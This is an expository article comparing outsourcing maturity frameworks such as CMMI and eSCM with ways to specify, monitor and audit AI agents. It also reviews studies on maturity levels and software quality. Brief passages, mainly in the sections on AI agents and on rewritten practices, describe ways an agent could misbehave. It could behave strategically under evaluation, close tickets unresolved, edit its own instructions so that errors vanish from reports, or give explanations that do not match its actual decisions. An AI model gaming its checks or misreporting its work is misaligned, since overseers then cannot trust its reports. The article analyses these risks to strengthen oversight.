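# Outsourcing process maturity frameworks as specifications and oversight for AI agent work

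## How outsourced knowledge work is defined and checked, and the comparison with AI agents

In outsourcing, one organisation, the client, pays another, the provider, for a product or service that the client could have produced itself. When the work consists of handling information, such as processing insurance claims or writing software, the client has to describe it well enough for outsiders to do it, and then check whether they did it properly. Companies and regulators have spent decades developing methods for both. Researchers and industry groups collected some of these methods in process maturity frameworks, which are graded lists of practices that examiners can use to appraise how an organisation works. Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, software systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It is not yet clear how well methods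 developed for outside providers will work for agents.

### Outsourcing, offshoring and BPO

ISO's international standard, *Guidance on outsourcing* (2014), makes the provider responsible for performing the service, while the client remains accountable for it. A company that outsources its invoicing, for example, is still accountable if the invoices are wrong.

Offshoring means moving work to another country, and people often confuse it with outsourcing. *World Investment Report 2004* (2004), from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, distinguishes the two by who does the work and where. Bank of America offshored work both to another company and within the bank. It paid the Indian company Infosys to develop software, which was also outsourcing. In 2004 it also announced a wholly owned back-office centre in Hyderabad, which was not outsourcing because the work stayed inside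 the bank. The term "offshoring" is used loosely, though, and the US Government Accountability Office found no commonly accepted definition of it when it wrote *Current Government Data Provide Limited Insight into Offshoring of Services* (2004).

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying an outside provider to run a recurring process, such as handling claims or checking invoices. Unlike a project to build one piece of software, the work has no natural end and produces results continuously.

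Histories of outsourcing usually start with a 1989 contract between IBM and the photography company Eastman Kodak, although firms had shared time on outside computers since the 1960s. IBM took over Kodak's central computing and consolidated three data centres into one. Hundreds of Kodak staff moved to an IBM subsidiary, according to Computer Weekly. Michael Corbett, chairman of a professional association for outsourcing, called the deal "ground zero" in a foreword to the *eSourcing Capability Model for Service Providers (eSCM-SP)* by Hyder, Heston and colleagues (2010). Whether other firms copied Kodak is less certain. A 1992 study by Loh and Venkatraman pointed to a "Kodak effect", but *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing*, a later study of 175 firms that outsourced between 1985 and 1995, found no evidence of one.

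During the 1990s companies extended outsourcing from computing to customer care, accounting and human resources. Corbett reports that in surveys of the association's members, "mixed-bag" outcomes, with some but not all of the intended benefits, prevailed by eight to one. The members work in outsourcing, so this figure is unlikely to be too pessimistic.

### The life of a contract: checking invoices

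Suppose a manufacturer receives 10,000 invoices a month. Before the company pays one, a clerk compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The clerk approves the payment if all three match; otherwise, someone has to find out why. The manufacturer decides to outsource this checking.

Outsourcing begins with selecting a provider. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators, sets out what this involves for banks. A bank typically examines a candidate's finances, experience, key staff, internal controls and security. Having worked with the firm before is not an adequate substitute for this review.

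The two sides then specify the work by writing down what it must achieve. The specification might require the provider to approve an invoice only if the price and quantity match the order and the delivery record, and never to change a supplier's bank details. A service level agreement (SLA) adds measurable targets and the consequences of missing them. The SLA might require the provider to process 98% of invoices within three working days and make no more than five wrong approvals per thousand, with a lower fee if it fails. If the SLA set only a speed target, the provider would do best by approving every invoice without checking it, and the regulators warn against measures that encourage volume or speed without regard for accuracy.

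ISO calls the handover stage transition. Knowledge, systems and sometimes staff move from the client to the provider. The manufacturer's clerks explain the job, the provider's staff write procedures, and the two sides run a pilot, perhaps on the invoices of one factory. A formal sign-off then transfers responsibility for the service. Transition often reveals unforeseen costs, which is presumably why, under the standard, the client revises its business case at this point and considers abandoning the arrangement if the case no longer holds.

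Once delivery begins, the provider's clerks do the daily checking, and the manufacturer keeps a small group of its own people to deal with the provider. Clients tend to underestimate how many people this takes. The group mainly monitors the provider by reading performance reports, holding meetings and testing the controls. It may also look at how the clerks work, for instance whether they open the delivery record before they approve. The contract usually gives the client a right to audit, because a client that depends on the provider's reports sees only what the provider chose to measure.

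The client accepts work by judging it once it is finished. It does this at sign-off, when it decides that the provider can do the job, and again with each batch in a recurring service. The manufacturer might recheck 200 randomly chosen approved invoices each month. At the permitted error rate, it should expect about one wrong approval. If it finds six, it has good reason to reject the batch and ask the provider to redo it.

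Clients need to prepare for the end of an outsourcing contract from the start. Federal Reserve guidance recommends contract terms for an orderly move to another provider or back in-house, and for the return or destruction of the client's data. Those terms do not restore lost knowledge, and ISO warns that the client's understanding of the process may fade during the contract as people change jobs and the provider changes how it works. After five years, the manufacturer may have nobody left who can check an invoice or tell whether a new provider is checking invoices well.

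### AI agents in the provider's place

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a sequence of actions on its own, with a language model choosing the actions, their order and their number as the work proceeds. Ordinary invoice software compares the same fields in the same order every time, whereas an agent might open the purchase order, find that the quantities differ, search the company's email for an explanation and write to the warehouse before approving or rejecting the invoice.

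There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not choose one and instead applies four criteria to the products it catalogues. An agent must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change things in its environment as well as converse, and cope with under-specified instructions across a range of tasks. The last criterion is too strict here because it would exclude an agent that only checks invoices. But it is relevant to writing specifications, because people value agents partly for their ability to act on incomplete instructions.

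A client that hands invoices to an agent is in much the same position as one that hands them to a provider. It cannot watch everything, since watching 10,000 checks would cost about as much as doing them. It also knows things the provider does not, such as which supplier is in the middle of a dispute, and it must judge work it did not do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where "agent" means anyone who acts on another's behalf. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account of the problem to AI. In that account, delegation has three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on binding itself to good conduct, and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from those the principal would have made. With an AI agent, part of the residual loss comes from a specification gap, because the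 client cannot write down its objective completely. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. There is also an information gap, because the agent may act on sources that the client never sees and would have rejected.

An AI agent resembles an outsourcing provider more in its position than in its motives. A human provider may cut corners to protect its margin. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of that kind, though it also cites experiments in which language models behaved strategically when under evaluation. A badly stated objective can do similar damage without any such motive. The paper also points out that tasks differ in how easily the result can be verified and whether it can be undone. Flagging an invoice for review is easy to reverse, while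 paying a forged one may not be.

Some evidence suggests that users of AI agents face the same difficulty as outsourcing clients. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used posts from online forums to list 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, then presented these failures as scenarios to 73 experienced users. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are perceptions from a small group, and the researchers did not measure how often participants actually missed a failure. Still, the findings give a client little reason to rely on noticing problems as they arise.

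### Three kinds of document

A process maturity framework describes an organisation's practices. Well-known examples are CMMI, which began in software development, and the eSourcing Capability Models, which Carnegie Mellon University developed for outsourcing. An examiner who appraises the manufacturer's provider against such a framework, which contains nothing about invoices, checks whether the firm trains its staff, records what clients require and corrects recurring errors, and may award it a level.

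A specification describes what a task must achieve and the limits it must stay within. For example, it includes the rule that price and quantity must agree before anyone approves an invoice, but not the method the clerk uses to check this.

A standard operating procedure (SOP) describes the steps of a task. To check an invoice, for example, a worker opens it, finds the order number, calls up the order, compares the two line by line, and then does the same with the delivery record.

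A provider with an excellent rating may be working from a poor specification. Following the SOP also doesn't guarantee that the work meets the specification. If whoever wrote the SOP forgot about credit notes, a clerk may follow every step and still approve an invoice that the specification forbids. Another clerk may skip the steps and guess correctly.

Whether outsourcing frameworks could specify and oversee the work of AI agents is several questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. A maturity framework cannot specify how an agent should handle an invoice, since it contains no requirements for invoices, but it might help the company that runs the agent write good requirements and keep up good checks. Other questions are whether a specification that was sufficient for a human provider is sufficient for an agent, whether an agent will follow an SOP written for clerks,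 and whether monitoring, acceptance tests and audits will expose an agent's errors as well as they exposed those of people.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge

All these documents depend on what people can write down. Explicit knowledge is already in writing, like a rule that a manager must sign for any invoice above €10,000. Implicit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. For example, the manufacturer's clerks may all know that one supplier bills freight on a separate line and that the extra line is not an error. Any of them could write this down if someone thought to ask.

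Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His example was riding a bicycle, which a rider knows how to do without being able to explain how he or she keeps balance.

Knowledge missing from the documents can be implicit or tacit, though many writers call all of it "tacit". A client can recover implicit knowledge by asking better questions, but no amount of questioning will turn tacit knowledge into a complete set of instructions. *Transformational Technologies and the Creation of New Work Practices* (Leonardi and Bailey, 2008) addresses the problem of implicit knowledge in offshored engineering. It is often hard to know in advance which kind is missing. An experienced clerk who finds an invoice suspicious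 but cannot say why may turn out, after an hour of questions, to have been looking at the date format.

### The case for the comparison and the case against it

One argument for the comparison is that people have already tried out, with money at stake, ways of getting work from someone they cannot watch. Much of this practice applies whoever does the work. Rechecking a sample of 200 invoices, for example, reveals wrong approvals whether a clerk or an agent made them. Whale (2026), a lawyer who advises on outsourcing contracts, finds in *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing* that the hardest part is working out what the company requires and documenting the process, who makes the decisions and what a good outcome looks like, never the contract itself. Whale adds that AI requires similar discipline. A company that skips this work because the agent accepts a one-line instruction still needs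 it, and on this view it would do well to learn from those who made the same mistake with human providers.

The comparison is weaker in other respects, because outsourcing practice developed around people and firms. A provider signs a contract, answers for its errors and can lose the client's business, and its clerks can call the client when an instruction makes no sense. An agent that the client runs itself bears no liability, so the risk of errors returns to the client, as Whale also observes. The market has no standard yet for what an SLA for AI-delivered work should contain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a bias towards following instructions could also make an agent less likely to challenge a bad request. Even when a provider supplies the agent's work, older contracts are unlikely to deal properly with the arrangement, according to *AI agents* by Mottau and McNamara, two other lawyers,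 who note that most outsourcing prices still rest on some variant of time or headcount. The frameworks also assume human staff. Of the 84 practices that Hyder and colleagues list for providers, eleven concern staff management, including career development and rewards, and it is not obvious what an examiner should look for under those headings when a language model processes the invoices.

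## What the maturity frameworks contain

### From the Software CMM to CMMI

Process maturity frameworks grew out of the US Department of Defense's trouble with its software contractors. In the 1980s their software often arrived late or over budget, and the department had no reliable way to predict which contractors would do better. It funded the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, where Watts Humphrey, formerly of IBM, led work on a method for assessing contractors. Humphrey proposed a five-level scale adapted from an idea of the quality consultant Philip Crosby. Mark Paulk and colleagues at the SEI developed the scale into the Capability Maturity Model for Software (Software CMM), published in 1991 and revised in 1993.

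Maturity frameworks assume that good processes tend to produce good software. If this is true, it is useful to a buyer, because an examiner can inspect a contractor's processes before the contractor starts writing the client's program.

The CMM covered only software, but the provider that checks the manufacturer's invoices can illustrate its levels. At level 1 (Initial), how well the clerks check invoices depends on who is working that day. At level 2 (Repeatable), the team has agreed requirements with the client, works to a plan and controls changes to its documents, so it can repeat what worked before. A team serving another client may still work differently. At level 3 (Defined), the whole company has one standard process, trains people in it and lets each team adapt it. At level 4 (Managed), the company measures the process well enough to know its normal range. If wrong approvals usually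 run between two and four per thousand, the company investigates a month with seven. At level 5 (Optimizing), the company uses such figures to find the causes of errors, and it tests process changes before adopting them.

Each level above the first has its own key process areas, 18 in all, and each area has goals. To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy the goals of every area at that level and at the levels below. A company with excellent statistics but no control over its requirements therefore remains at level 1. Shared processes come before statistics because, if ten clerks each check invoices in their own way, their average error rate does not describe any process that someone could repair.

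The same order matters for the operator of an AI agent (the organisation that runs it), because software makes level 4 measurements easy to collect. An operator can log every step from the first day and chart error rates within a week, without having agreed with the client what counts as an error. Under the CMM, that operator's process would still be at level 1, even though it collects level 4 data.

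The CMM's success led to similar models for systems engineering, acquisition and human resources. Using several at once could cause conflict and confusion, according to InformIT's *CMMI Distilled* (2001). The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) worked with industry and government on a single replacement, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). The SEI's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2002), again sponsored by the Department of Defense, keeps the CMM's five levels but renames two. Level 2 became "Managed", previously the name of level 4, which became "Quantitatively Managed". A provider's claim to have a managed process therefore means little without the name of the model. CMMI's current owner, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT, added domains for data, people and virtual work in 2023.

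### The eSourcing model for providers

A company that outsources also has to negotiate a contract, transfer the work to the provider and perhaps take it back. Most quality models cover only design and delivery, although the start and end of a contract are often the most critical phases, according to *eSCM-SP*, a short guide from Van Haren Publishing, which publishes the eSourcing models. In a foreword to Hyder and colleagues, Anthony Macina, a retired IBM manager who advised the developers, writes that the largest single cause of failed service contracts is the lack of standards for contracting and for managing the client relationship.

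Carnegie Mellon tried to fill that gap with the eSourcing Capability Model for Service Providers (eSCM-SP), first released in 2001. A different centre at the university, the IT Services Qualification Center, developed it, though Paulk was again a co-author. The model also covers in-house teams that serve another part of the same company, so it could apply to a manufacturer's IT department running an AI agent for the finance department.

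Each of the 84 practices has a place on three dimensions: sourcing life-cycle stage, capability area, and capability level. The stage is initiation, delivery, completion, or "ongoing" for practices that apply throughout. The ten capability areas group practices by subject.

| Capability area | Number of practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Management | 8 | Process Assets; Version & Change Control |
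| People Management | 11 | Define Roles; Plan & Deliver Training |
| Performance Management | 11 | Verify Processes; Capability Baselines |
| Relationship Management | 8 | Client Interactions; Cultural Fit |
| Technology Management | 6 | Control Technology; Technology Licenses |
| Threat Management | 7 | Security; Disaster Recovery |
| Contracting | 11 | Gather Requirements; Create Contracts |
| Service Design & Deployment | 8 | Service Specification; Verify Design |
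| Service Delivery | 8 | Verify Service Commitments; Prevent Known Problems |
| Service Transfer | 6 | Personnel Transferred In; Knowledge Transferred Out |

The first six areas contain 51 of the 84 practices and deal mostly with how the provider runs its organisation. Only eight practices fall under service delivery, the area closest to checking invoices each day.

A practice consists of a statement of intent and a list of activities. *Field Studies in Offshoring and Process Standardization* (Balint, 2010), a dissertation about a delivery centre that adopted the model, gives the example of Control Technology, which is meant to control changes to the provider's technical systems. The provider has to identify which kinds of change need tracking, choose and document its methods, inventory its technology and record the changes.

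The Control Technology practice is easy to apply to AI agents. The operator's inventory would list the language model and its version, the agent's instructions and the tools it can use, and a new version from the language model's supplier would count as a change. But the practice doesn't specify how to control that change, for instance how many old invoices the operator should run through the new version before trusting it. Van Haren Publishing lists this among the maturity model's constraints. The practices set requirements for establishing processes but don't supply the processes, and each provider has to define its own measures.

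To certify a provider, an outside team reviews evidence for every practice relevant to the level. Balint describes the requirements as strict, with the team looking for both documents and signs that people use them, either in the organisation's activities or in interviews. A certificate lasts up to two years, and some firms adopt the practices without seeking certification because the process takes so much time and money. Clients can also consult a certified provider's Practice Satisfaction Profile. This may be more useful to the manufacturer than the level, since the provider might be weak in the one practice the manufacturer cares about.

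The levels resemble those of the CMM. A level 2 provider has procedures for consistently meeting its clients' requirements, and a level 3 provider manages its performance consistently across contracts. A level 4 provider also adds value through innovation. Level 5 adds no practices; a provider reaches it by sustaining its performance for at least two years, as shown by successive certifications.

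### Why clients have a model of their own

A good provider can still fail if its client doesn't know what it wants. Carnegie Mellon's centre began work on a second model, for clients, in 2003. *eSourcing Capability Model for Client Organizations (eSCM-CL)* (Hefley and Loesche, 2009) presents the result. The model has 95 practices in 17 capability areas, and its life-cycle adds an analysis stage at the beginning, in which the client examines how it works now and decides what, if anything, to outsource.

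The developers created the second model because many clients did their own side of the work badly, according to *The New eSourcing Capability Model for Client Companies*, a trade article on the first public draft. The draft listed 23 critical issues in outsourcing. One was that providers do not fully understand what clients need, partly because providers are not rigorous enough in gathering requirements and partly because clients cannot express them. The existing frameworks gave clients little help with this, and Hyder and colleagues found that most did not address every phase of the client's work.

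More than half of the provider's practices have a counterpart in the client model. Service Specification corresponds to the client's Service Definition and Prepare Service Requirements, and the provider's verification of its commitments corresponds to the client's Define SLAs & Measures and Performance Monitoring. Other client practices, such as Business Case and Continuation Decision, have no obvious equivalent in the provider model because a provider does not decide whether its client keeps outsourcing.

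| Level | Software CMM | CMMI 1.1 | eSourcing, providers | eSourcing, clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Initial | Providing services | Performing sourcing |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managed | Consistently meeting requirements | Consistently managing sourcing |
| 3 | Defined | Defined | Managing organizational performance | Managing organizational sourcing performance |
| 4 | Managed | Quantitatively Managed | Proactively enhancing value | Proactively enhancing value |
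| 5 | Optimizing | Optimizing | Sustaining excellence | Sustaining excellence |

The same level number means different things in different models. The biggest difference is at level 4, where the emphasis is on statistical control in CMMI and on value in the eSourcing models. A client company at level 1 outsources ad hoc, with little thought beyond its immediate needs. To reach level 2, it has to set measurable objectives and define how it will track them.

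A company that runs its own AI agent is both client and operator, so the two models apply to it. It may easily overlook the client model because no outside firm is asking it for requirements or sending it a contract to sign.

### Four practices rewritten for AI agents

Four of the provider's practices cover the manufacturer's contract from specification to exit. The readings and rewritten versions below are based on the practices' titles and follow the pattern of Control Technology. They are not the model's official wording. In each rewritten version, the operator must meet the requirement.

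**Service Specification** belongs to the design of the service. A human provider has to write down what the service will do, so that its designers have something to work from and someone can later verify the design. For the manufacturer, that means turning "check our invoices" into rules about prices, quantities and bank details. The provider can get away with some gaps, because a clerk who meets an invoice in an unexpected currency will probably ask. An operator has less reason to count on that:

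Each task the agent performs should have a specification that states the result the agent must achieve, the records it may read, the actions it may take and the cases it must pass to a person. The client should agree to the specification. The agent should be tested against it before starting work, and again whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

An operator could start work with this right away, but an agent could not check an invoice without the actual rules. Only the client can say whether a one-cent difference counts as a mismatch, which version of a delivery record prevails if the warehouse corrected it later, and what to do when there is no delivery record.

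**Verify Service Commitments** applies once delivery has begun. The provider compares its results with its promises, in this case the SLA's targets for speed and wrong approvals. Whether the clerks follow the procedure is a separate matter, which the model appears to cover under Verify Processes. For an agent, the practice might read:

An organization that uses an agent should calculate every commitment from records the agent cannot alter, and have a person or a separate system recheck a random sample of approvals. It should report the results separately for each version of the agent, and decide in advance which result stops the agent and who may restart it.

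An agent could do part of this work by calculating turnaround time from timestamps and writing the monthly report. Wrong approvals are harder to count because someone has to know the correct decision. If an agent approved an invoice because it misread a rule, it may well misread the rule again when it rechecks its own work. Before an agent could count wrong approvals, the operator would have to define them, set a sample size and provide a source of correct answers that doesn't depend on the agent being tested.

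**Prevent Known Problems** comes after another delivery practice, Correct Problems. If new clerks keep rejecting invoices from the supplier that bills freight on a separate line, correcting the problem means approving the rejected invoices, while preventing it means telling all the clerks and changing the written procedure for those who join later. Clerks usually remember what a colleague has told them, but an agent may start the next invoice without any record of the correction unless the operator has put it in the instructions or in a memory that the agent consults.

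> Every known failure should be recorded and turned into a test case. Its cause should be found and fixed, whether it lies in the specification, the instructions, the data, the tools or the model. All the tests should then be rerun, since a change that fixes one failure can cause another.

An agent could group similar errors and propose a change, but it would first need to know how many similar errors make a known problem and who has the authority to alter its instructions. The question of authority is more serious, because an agent that could edit its own instructions might stop the false rejections by ignoring extra lines on every invoice. The known problem would disappear from the reports, and the manufacturer would start paying for things it never ordered.

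**Knowledge Transferred Out** applies at the end of the contract, when the provider passes on what it has learned to the client or a new provider. The client model has a practice with the same title, but it covers the handover from client to provider at the start. A departing human provider would hand over its procedures and its records of unusual cases. Some of its staff may also move, under Personnel Transferred Out, and take unwritten knowledge with them.

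An agent makes some of this easier. The operator can copy its instructions and settings exactly, which nobody can do with a clerk's experience. The copy may be of little use, though, if it only works with a model that the client has no right to use. A version for operators would have to allow for that:

> The handover should include the specification, instructions, list of exceptions, test cases and decision logs, all usable without the current model or supplier. Someone who has seen nothing else should then use them to process a sample of invoices.

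An agent could draft much of this package if the operator told it who the recipient is, what the contract entitles them to and which records contain other clients' data. Someone would have to compare the draft with the logs, because a language model's explanation of why it approved an invoice may not match what led to the approval.

### CMMI AIM, the AI maturity model of 2026

CMMI's owners have since written their own AI guidance, CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM), which adds material to the existing model. According to an early summary, CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), all 31 practice areas now have AI content, and 126 of the 276 practices (46%) have a total of 157 specific additions. The other 150 practices apply to AI work unchanged.

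AIM distinguishes three usage scenarios. In the first, people do the work and AI assists them, as when a clerk asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar tax code means. In the second, AI does the work under human oversight, and in the third it works independently. The second scenario was named "verified augmentation" in the first summary and "autonomous augmentation" in April, but it involves human oversight in both. An agent that approves invoices without a person confirming each step could belong to the second or the third, depending on how closely people supervise it. Neither summary sets an error limit or an approval rule for any scenario, so an operator can use the scenarios to classify an agent but will need other criteria to decide whether it is ready to work alone.

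The CMMI Institute, a subsidiary of ISACA, launched AIM in July 2026. ISACA had earlier announced the launch for a conference on 23 and 24 June, but the institute's product page, *CMMI AIM*, later listed it for July. The institute published an infographic, *Transform AI into Enterprise Advantage with CMMI AIM* (2026), on 15 July, and SecurityBrief UK also reported on the launch. To read the practices, users need a separate subscription from the one for the ordinary model, according to the institute's *CMMI Model Access Updates* (2026).

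A working group of more than 25 people wrote the content, and about 100 companies commented on it. IBM Consulting was the founding sponsor, though the early summary had named IBM Global and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG as sponsors. Many of the members listed in CMMI Institute's *Acknowledgements* are consultants, and several are lead appraisers, who conduct CMMI appraisals. They know the method well, and some also stand to gain from demand for it.

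AIM appraises organisations. According to ISACA, an appraisal must cover data, security, and either development or services, and a company can add any of the other five domains. AIM leaves existing CMMI ratings unchanged, so a provider with only an ordinary level 5 rating has not had its use of AI appraised under AIM.

In November 2026, Infosys became the first organisation to reach AIM's level 5. Lagonsin (2026), in *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5*, reports that the assessment sampled more than 1,000 projects and examined how the company governs, deploys and measures AI. A sample that large can show whether a firm of more than 325,000 people works consistently. It would not show whether the manufacturer can trust one particular agent with its invoices, and the invoice work might not be among the projects sampled. Infosys had also taken part in the pilot. Its chief delivery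 officer says in ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026* that the company contributed to the content and the assessment method. A director of Benchmarked, the firm that assessed Infosys, belonged to the working group.

The SEI, where CMMI began, has developed a separate AI Adoption Maturity Model with the consulting firm Accenture. This model too is about how organisations adopt AI. The developers interviewed more than two dozen executives and surveyed nearly 600 practitioners, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework*.

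### Requirements on the client, the operator and the agent

The way a practice is defined shows who would have to carry it out, whether or not it improves results. Service Definition, Define SLAs & Measures and Continuation Decision read as requirements on the client, because they settle what the client wants and whether it is getting it. An agent could collect figures for these decisions or draft the documents, but if it also made the decisions, the client would no longer have its own standard for judging the work.

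Most of the provider model can be read as requirements on the operator. Control Technology, Verify Design, Correct Problems and Disaster Recovery need little change beyond a new list of what can go wrong. The operator and the client share Service Specification, since the operator can write the document but depends on the client for its rules. A few practices, such as Plan & Deliver Training, need more thought. Training still makes sense for the people who supervise the agent, but the nearest equivalent for the agent itself is changing its instructions and testing it again.

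An agent could not take on any of the four rewritten practices as a whole. Each requires an organisation to set up a procedure, give people authority and keep evidence, and an agent that checks invoices cannot do any of this on its own. Once the operator has written the procedure, though, an agent could do some of the work within a practice, such as keeping the technology inventory up to date, calculating turnaround times, sorting errors by type or drafting the handover documents. Each of these ordinary tasks needs its own specification.

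## Maturity ratings and project results

If the practices in these frameworks are worth following, organisations that follow them should produce better work than those that don't. Researchers have tested this on software projects, where firms record defects, hours and delivery dates. Most results favour mature organisations. But these results come from people writing programs, so applying them to invoice checking requires a further argument, and applying them to an AI agent requires another.

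### Fewer defects at higher levels

The best-known figures come from *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (1997), in which Diaz and Sligo compared 34 projects in the company's Government Electronics Division. They counted problems that were caught only after the phase of work in which they arose, such as a design error found during coding. They converted the code into equivalent lines of assembly language to compare programs in different languages.

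| CMM level | Defects per million lines | Productivity, relative to level 2 | Speed, relative to an older project | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not available | not available | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 890 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 411 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 205 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 126 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 9 |

Defects fell by roughly half at each step. Speed and productivity dipped at level 3, apparently because staff had to learn too many new procedures at once.

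The table compares different projects rather than following the same ones as they matured. Each project also scored its own activities from 1 to 10 every quarter. Many projects were still under way, so Diaz and Sligo, who both worked for the division, scaled the amount of code by the share of the work completed. The division was running separate campaigns for quality and speed at the time, and Diaz and Sligo acknowledge that maturity doesn't account for all the improvement.

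A series of papers about one IT company gives better evidence. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 of the company's software products. Mature processes took extra effort but raised quality, and the time saved on rework outweighed the extra effort, so the more mature projects were quicker and took less work overall. An earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), found that a 1% increase in quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. Savings were larger in supporting work, such as management and quality assurance, than in development itself. Quality improved less with each new round of process improvement.

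Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, followed 33 products from development through customer acceptance tests and into use. Products that were good at one stage tended to be good at the next, so Harter and Slaughter conclude that a company has to design quality in and cannot add it by testing at the end. More mature processes were associated with higher quality at every stage, but the direct link was weakest once the software was in use, where one of the two estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

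Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, studied how serious defects were, since a company could cut its defect count by fixing only minor ones. They analysed 7,545 defects in an inventory system that a large IT firm built over twenty years, as the firm rose from level 1 to level 5. The firm and its customer audited each other's defect reports, so the evidence does not depend on one side's account. At higher levels, a smaller share of the defects were severe, meaning that they crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. The firm fell from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering. Because the share of severe defects was higher when the level was lower, the passage of time alone is a less likely explanation.

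The benefit of a higher maturity level depended on the project. In the statistical model, the share of severe defects found during development was 69% at level 1 and 44% at level 5 for large projects, but the level made little difference for small ones. The share also fell from 64% to 47% between the lowest and highest levels when requirements were clear, but hardly fell when they were ambiguous. Among defects that surfaced after delivery, higher levels helped about equally whether the requirements were clear or not.

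These papers all seem to describe the same division of one company. They amount to one case with unusually good records, so their findings don't confirm one another as results from four companies would.

### Agrawal and Chari's 37 projects

In *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (2007), Agrawal and Chari studied what still determined project results at firms that had already reached level 5. They collected data on 41 projects from four software outsourcing firms, then dropped four projects with incomplete or inconsistent records. Of the remaining 37 projects, 34 were business applications. The average program had about 360,000 lines of code.

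They measured three results. Effort was the number of person-days worked from the end of the requirements stage to the end of the customer's acceptance tests. Cycle time was the number of calendar days from the delivery of the agreed requirements until the software passed those tests. They measured quality by counting the defects found in the customer's first three months of use. They then tried to predict each result from factors that earlier research had linked to it, including the program's size and complexity, the team's skill, the supervisor's experience, schedule pressure, the quality of the requirements and the number of times the requirements changed.

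Agrawal and Chari added these factors to a regression one at a time and kept a factor only if it had a statistically significant effect. Only size did. For effort, the result was:

Effort in person-days = 89.12 × (thousands of lines of code)^0.61

Doubling a program's size therefore increases effort by about 53%. The corresponding equations give about 23% more defects and 21% more calendar time. Calendar time grows more slowly than effort partly because larger projects had larger teams.

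To test the equations, they repeatedly set aside five projects, fitted the equations to the rest and predicted the results of those five. The average error was about 12% for effort and cycle time, and about 49% for defects. Equations fitted to one firm's projects also predicted effort and cycle time well at the other three firms. This was unusual, since an earlier study of European Space Agency data had found large differences in productivity between organisations.

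Agrawal and Chari conclude that some of the biggest benefits of maturity come from lower variance. Suppose a program takes a disorganised firm 1,000 days with a strong team and 2,000 with a weak one. If a mature firm's reviews, training and shared methods narrow this gap, the outcome depends less on which team the client gets. The client gains even if the average project costs the same, because it can plan around a date the provider will probably meet.

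This reading is plausible, but the data cannot establish it. Every project was at level 5, so there was no less mature group whose variance could be compared. The comparison is instead with other researchers' samples, often from older projects that used different tools.

Some of the factors also varied little. On average, the requirements changed only seven times after the two sides had agreed on them, and most projects had high ratings for their requirements. In 21 of the 37 projects, management had not shortened the team's schedule. A factor that hardly varies cannot explain differences between projects, even if it would matter when it did vary. The researchers' contacts at the firms suggested that the requirements were so good because the providers had taught clients better practices and helped them write the requirements. Maturity may have made projects more predictable through that help,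 in which case a client that hands over a poor specification shouldn't expect the same predictability. The sample was also small, and some projects lacked data on some factors, so the regressions could easily have missed moderate effects.

The 12% error may also be misleading, because the regressions predict the logarithm of effort and the researchers may have calculated the error on that scale. A typical project took 1,353 person-days, which has a logarithm of 7.21, and an estimate that misses this logarithm by 12% corresponds to about 570 or 3,200 person-days. The paper's formula for the error refers to effort itself, so the figure may be a true 12% error in effort. But size accounts for only about two thirds of the variation in the logarithm of effort, and with projects of such different sizes, the remaining third looks too large for an average error of 12%. If the error was calculated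 on logarithms, part of the contrast between effort and defects is also an artefact, because the same absolute error is a larger percentage of a smaller logarithm.

### Differences inside level 5 firms

An analysis of 79 projects at a leading CMMI level 5 firm found that productivity differed considerably between projects, even after accounting for size. Such differences should be small if level 5 removed most sources of variation other than size. The analysis compared each project with the most efficient ones and estimated the potential for higher productivity at about 50%. The method tends to count unexplained differences as inefficiency, so the true figure may be lower. Still, the inefficient projects had problems with unfamiliar technology and changing customer requirements, although changing requirements made no measurable difference in Agrawal and Chari's sample.

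Level 5 firms do not always follow their standard process either. In *The Impact of Process Choice in High Maturity Environments*, Ramasubbu and Balan (2009) followed 112 projects at two large offshore software firms for three years. Both firms prescribed a heavily planned process, but 34 teams got permission to use agile methods, which plan only the near future in detail, for at least part of the job. These teams' projects differed from the rest (they tended to be smaller, for example, and were more likely to involve new technology), so the researchers compared them with similar projects that had kept to the standard process.

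The agile teams reused more code than the comparison projects and spent less of their time fixing bugs that customers had reported (1.2% of hours against 5.3%). But they delivered more defects, about 7 per million lines against 2, although both figures are low. The firms' process groups approved the teams' departure from the standard process and continued to monitor them.

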